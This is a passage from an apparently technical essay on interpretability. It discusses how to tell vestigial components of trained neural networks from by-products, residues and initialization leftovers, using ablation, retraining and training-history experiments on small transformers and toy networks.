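The most direct experiment is to train the network without the early stage, as Singh and colleagues did when they blocked ICL. The result is informative only if the later mechanism still forms, as CIWL did in their experiment. Otherwise, a component might be missing only because the whole later mechanism failed to form.

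The block may have effects of its own, because preventing layer 1 from attending to the previous token limits what that layer can do for any strategy, not just ICL. The best way to address this is to skip the stage in several ways with different side effects. ICL never emerged in Singh's two-layer networks when they represented positions with fixed sine waves or with rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to position, or when they were trained on a much smaller dataset. Measuring how much each of these networks depends on layer 1 would be a stronger test than the block alone, as long as the networks rely on CIWL.

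Freezing and transplanting test one part at a time. An experimenter could freeze a head at its starting weights until the early stage is over, then unfreeze it to see whether it still acquires the suspicious pattern. They could also swap that head between a normal network and one that skipped the early stage, then continue training both. If the pattern lasted in the network that skipped the early stage and didn't develop in the normal one, later training would neither build the pattern nor remove it, as one would expect of a vestige.

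Deleting the part from the finished network and continuing training takes less compute. If the part grows back, current training can produce it. If it doesn't, the learning rate may have been too low to rebuild anything. To check for this, the experimenter can delete a part of similar size that the network clearly uses and see whether it recovers.

Together, these tests can distinguish a vestige from the main alternatives. For a by-product, the table applies when the network still uses the mechanism that produces it.

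| Explanation | Early stage skipped | New random start | Deleted, then more training | Training loss on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vestige | Missing or different | Usually forms again | Stays away | No change |
| By-product | Still forms | Usually forms again | Grows back | No change, or falls |
| Equilibrium residue | Still forms | Usually forms again | Grows back | Rises slightly |
| Leftover initialization | Still there | Missing or different | Stays away | No change |

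One pair of runs is not enough, because networks also differ by chance. Dahiya and Blondin's selection procedure found 21 harmful heads in the official Pythia-160M model but 12 in a separately trained one. In two GPT-2 runs, different heads became the main suppressors, so researchers need to match heads by behavior rather than by their position in the network. Where possible, they should give the changed run the same starting weights and batches as the original.

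### A useless weight without a useful past

By-products are the alternative most likely to be mistaken for vestiges. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) describes a clear example. Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million weights on text and code. They then multiplied its matrices to get virtual weights, each of which measures how strongly one unit, such as an input token, directly affects another, such as the score of an output token.

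The model can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

The researchers attribute such weights to interference between connections that share limited space. The model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 numbers in its residual stream, so the tokens cannot all have separate directions. For example, suppose the stream had only two numbers, and the scores of "E" and "T" were the first and second numbers. If "IN" wrote (1, 1), then "E" and "T", its two common successors, would each get a score of 1.

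The model must also learn that "utions" follows "sol". If "sol" writes (1, −1) and the score of "utions" is the first number minus half the second, then "utions" scores 1.5 after "sol", above "E" at 1 and "T" at −1. But "utions" also scores 0.5 after "IN", although no training example rewarded this. If the stream had a third number, "sol" and "utions" could use a direction of their own, and the unwanted 0.5 would disappear.

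Turner's team measured how much each virtual weight changes the real model's predictions and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" has about a thousandth of the effect of the strongest weights from "IN" because other paths outweigh it, and removing it lowers the loss.

They measured the weight only in the finished model, which would normally leave its past use uncertain. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so raising its score there could not have lowered the loss at any step, and the weight is therefore not a vestige. Some of the weight's size may come from the random starting weights, because the model trained without weight decay. Measuring the same virtual weight at step 0 would show how much. The deletion test cannot be used, because no edit to the model's own matrices removes just one virtual weight.

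Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Some of these weights may have been useful earlier in training, but interference can also produce connections that were never useful, so finding many weights with little effect is not evidence that vestiges are common.

In the same model, a feature that marks line breaks in computer code gets its largest direct inputs from the token's position in the text. An almost opposite signal arrives through attention and cancels them, leaving a roughly constant sum. In Saphra's hypothetical case of a vestigial head, later parts also learn to cancel an old output. Two canceling effects in a finished network are therefore weak evidence that either once had a separate use.

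### Residues, starting weights and errors

An equilibrium residue can look like a vestige if researchers test it only on held-out data, because its small benefit may be limited to the training examples.

In modular addition, the starting weights are a strong rival explanation because a random embedding contains every frequency. Nanda cites a video by Eric Michaud in the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the forum post that preceded his paper. In the video, the numbers form a circle when the trained embedding is viewed along its two main directions. The starting embedding already looks roughly circular along those same directions. Nanda adds that it is hard to tell a pattern that existed at the start from one that emerged within the first 200 steps of training.

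Starting weights can also decide the outcome without leaving any trace of their original values. They help determine which frequency dominates each neuron, as He and colleagues found. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay in a two-layer network as a single threshold that a frequency must cross to survive. Training can then maintain the surviving frequencies long after decay has erased the starting values. A new random start would change which frequencies dominate even if training maintains them, so such a change doesn't show that the old pattern was a leftover.

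Other apparent vestiges may be measurement errors. When Dahiya and Blondin compared only the two names in the prompt, replacing the copying heads clearly helped in all four models. On a stricter score, which also required the correct name to gain on an unrelated name, the improvement was clearly above zero in only two. A researcher who relied on one score could conclude that a component had lost its use when only the way its effect shows up had changed.

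### Five candidates

The table applies the four premises to five cases from earlier sections.

| Component | Past use | Lost use | Idle now | Depends on the early stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 in the CIWL network | Tested: ICL needed it | Tested: ICL has gone | Tested and false: CIWL needs it | Partly tested: a run without ICL exists, but its dependence on layer 1 is unreported |
| Sixth embedding frequency | Untested | Untested | Partly tested: deleting it from the logits did no harm | Untested |
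| Non-key Fourier components | Partly tested: early on, they answered the training pairs | Partly tested: they became worse at doing so alone | Partly tested: removal helps on held-out pairs, but its effect on training pairs is unreported | Indirect evidence against: similar components exist in networks that never memorized first |
| Early copying heads, Pythia-160M | Partly tested: they promoted the repeated name | Partly tested: the effect shrank | Partly tested: they later helped with the right answer | Untested |
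| Persistent features, Pythia-160M | Untested: many were present early, but their early effect is unknown | Untested | Tested and false for the group | Untested |

The copying heads initially hurt performance on the naming task, so their effect on that task cannot explain why they formed. They may have lowered the loss on ordinary text, where repeating a recent name is often right, but Dahiya and Blondin did not measure this. To establish a past use that could explain why the heads formed, a researcher would have to ablate them at step 2,000 and show that the loss on ordinary text rises.

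The persistent features have an effect as a group, but removing the 32 that respond to recognizable things barely changed the loss. Removing the same 32 at step 1,000 would show whether they mattered more then. If they did, the next experiment would be to look for rare inputs on which they still matter.

An experimenter could remove the sixth frequency from the finished embedding and keep training. If the argument from persistence is right, the frequency should grow back. If it didn't, but a deleted key frequency did, that would weaken the argument and make a historical explanation more plausible.

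### Can history choose between two explanations?

Two explanations may fit a finished network equally well. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried to interpret each neuron in the 85 perfect circuits as a logic gate. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started with only two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might be carrying them out. This produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

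Training history may help us choose between two circuits, A and B, that both reproduce the finished network's answers. Suppose A's parts formed together and have depended on one another at every checkpoint since, while B's parts formed at different times and did not work as a unit until the end. This is good evidence that A's parts belong together. A's success is also less likely to be a coincidence, because A fits the network at many checkpoints and B fits it only at the last one.

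The finished network's computation depends only on its weights and input, so its training history alone doesn't establish that it computes its answers by A. If A and B predict different results for some intervention on the finished network, that intervention can decide between them, and the history is useful mainly for suggesting which intervention to try. If they predict the same results for every possible intervention, the history gives no further evidence about the present computation.

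Early groupings can also go out of date. If a researcher assumed that the two layers of the Omniglot network still worked together as they had at the peak of ICL, they would describe an induction circuit that no longer existed.

Barez and colleagues describe the more ambitious claim, central to developmental interpretability, that many properties that are hard to analyze at one checkpoint become understandable through their development. Their main example is the local learning coefficient, which can distinguish two models with the same training loss. But for a given loss function and dataset, the coefficient depends only on a network's weights, so it cannot distinguish two networks with the same weights but different training histories. Studying development also makes it possible to see when the coefficient changed and what else changed at the same time.

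Méloux and colleagues stopped training at different losses and added noise to the inputs. Noise reduced the number of perfect circuits but increased the total number of interpretations. They concluded that training conditions might reduce the number of possible explanations but were unlikely to leave only one. They did not use checkpoints to choose between explanations of a single network. Their XOR network is small enough that someone could repeat the search at every checkpoint and see how many of the 85 circuits worked throughout the later part of training.

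Explanations that describe the finished network the same way may lead to different predictions about new training runs. If the parts in A formed together because each made the others useful, preventing one from forming should hinder the rest. B does not predict this. An experiment that confirmed this would support A as an account of how training builds such networks, but B would still describe the existing network just as accurately.
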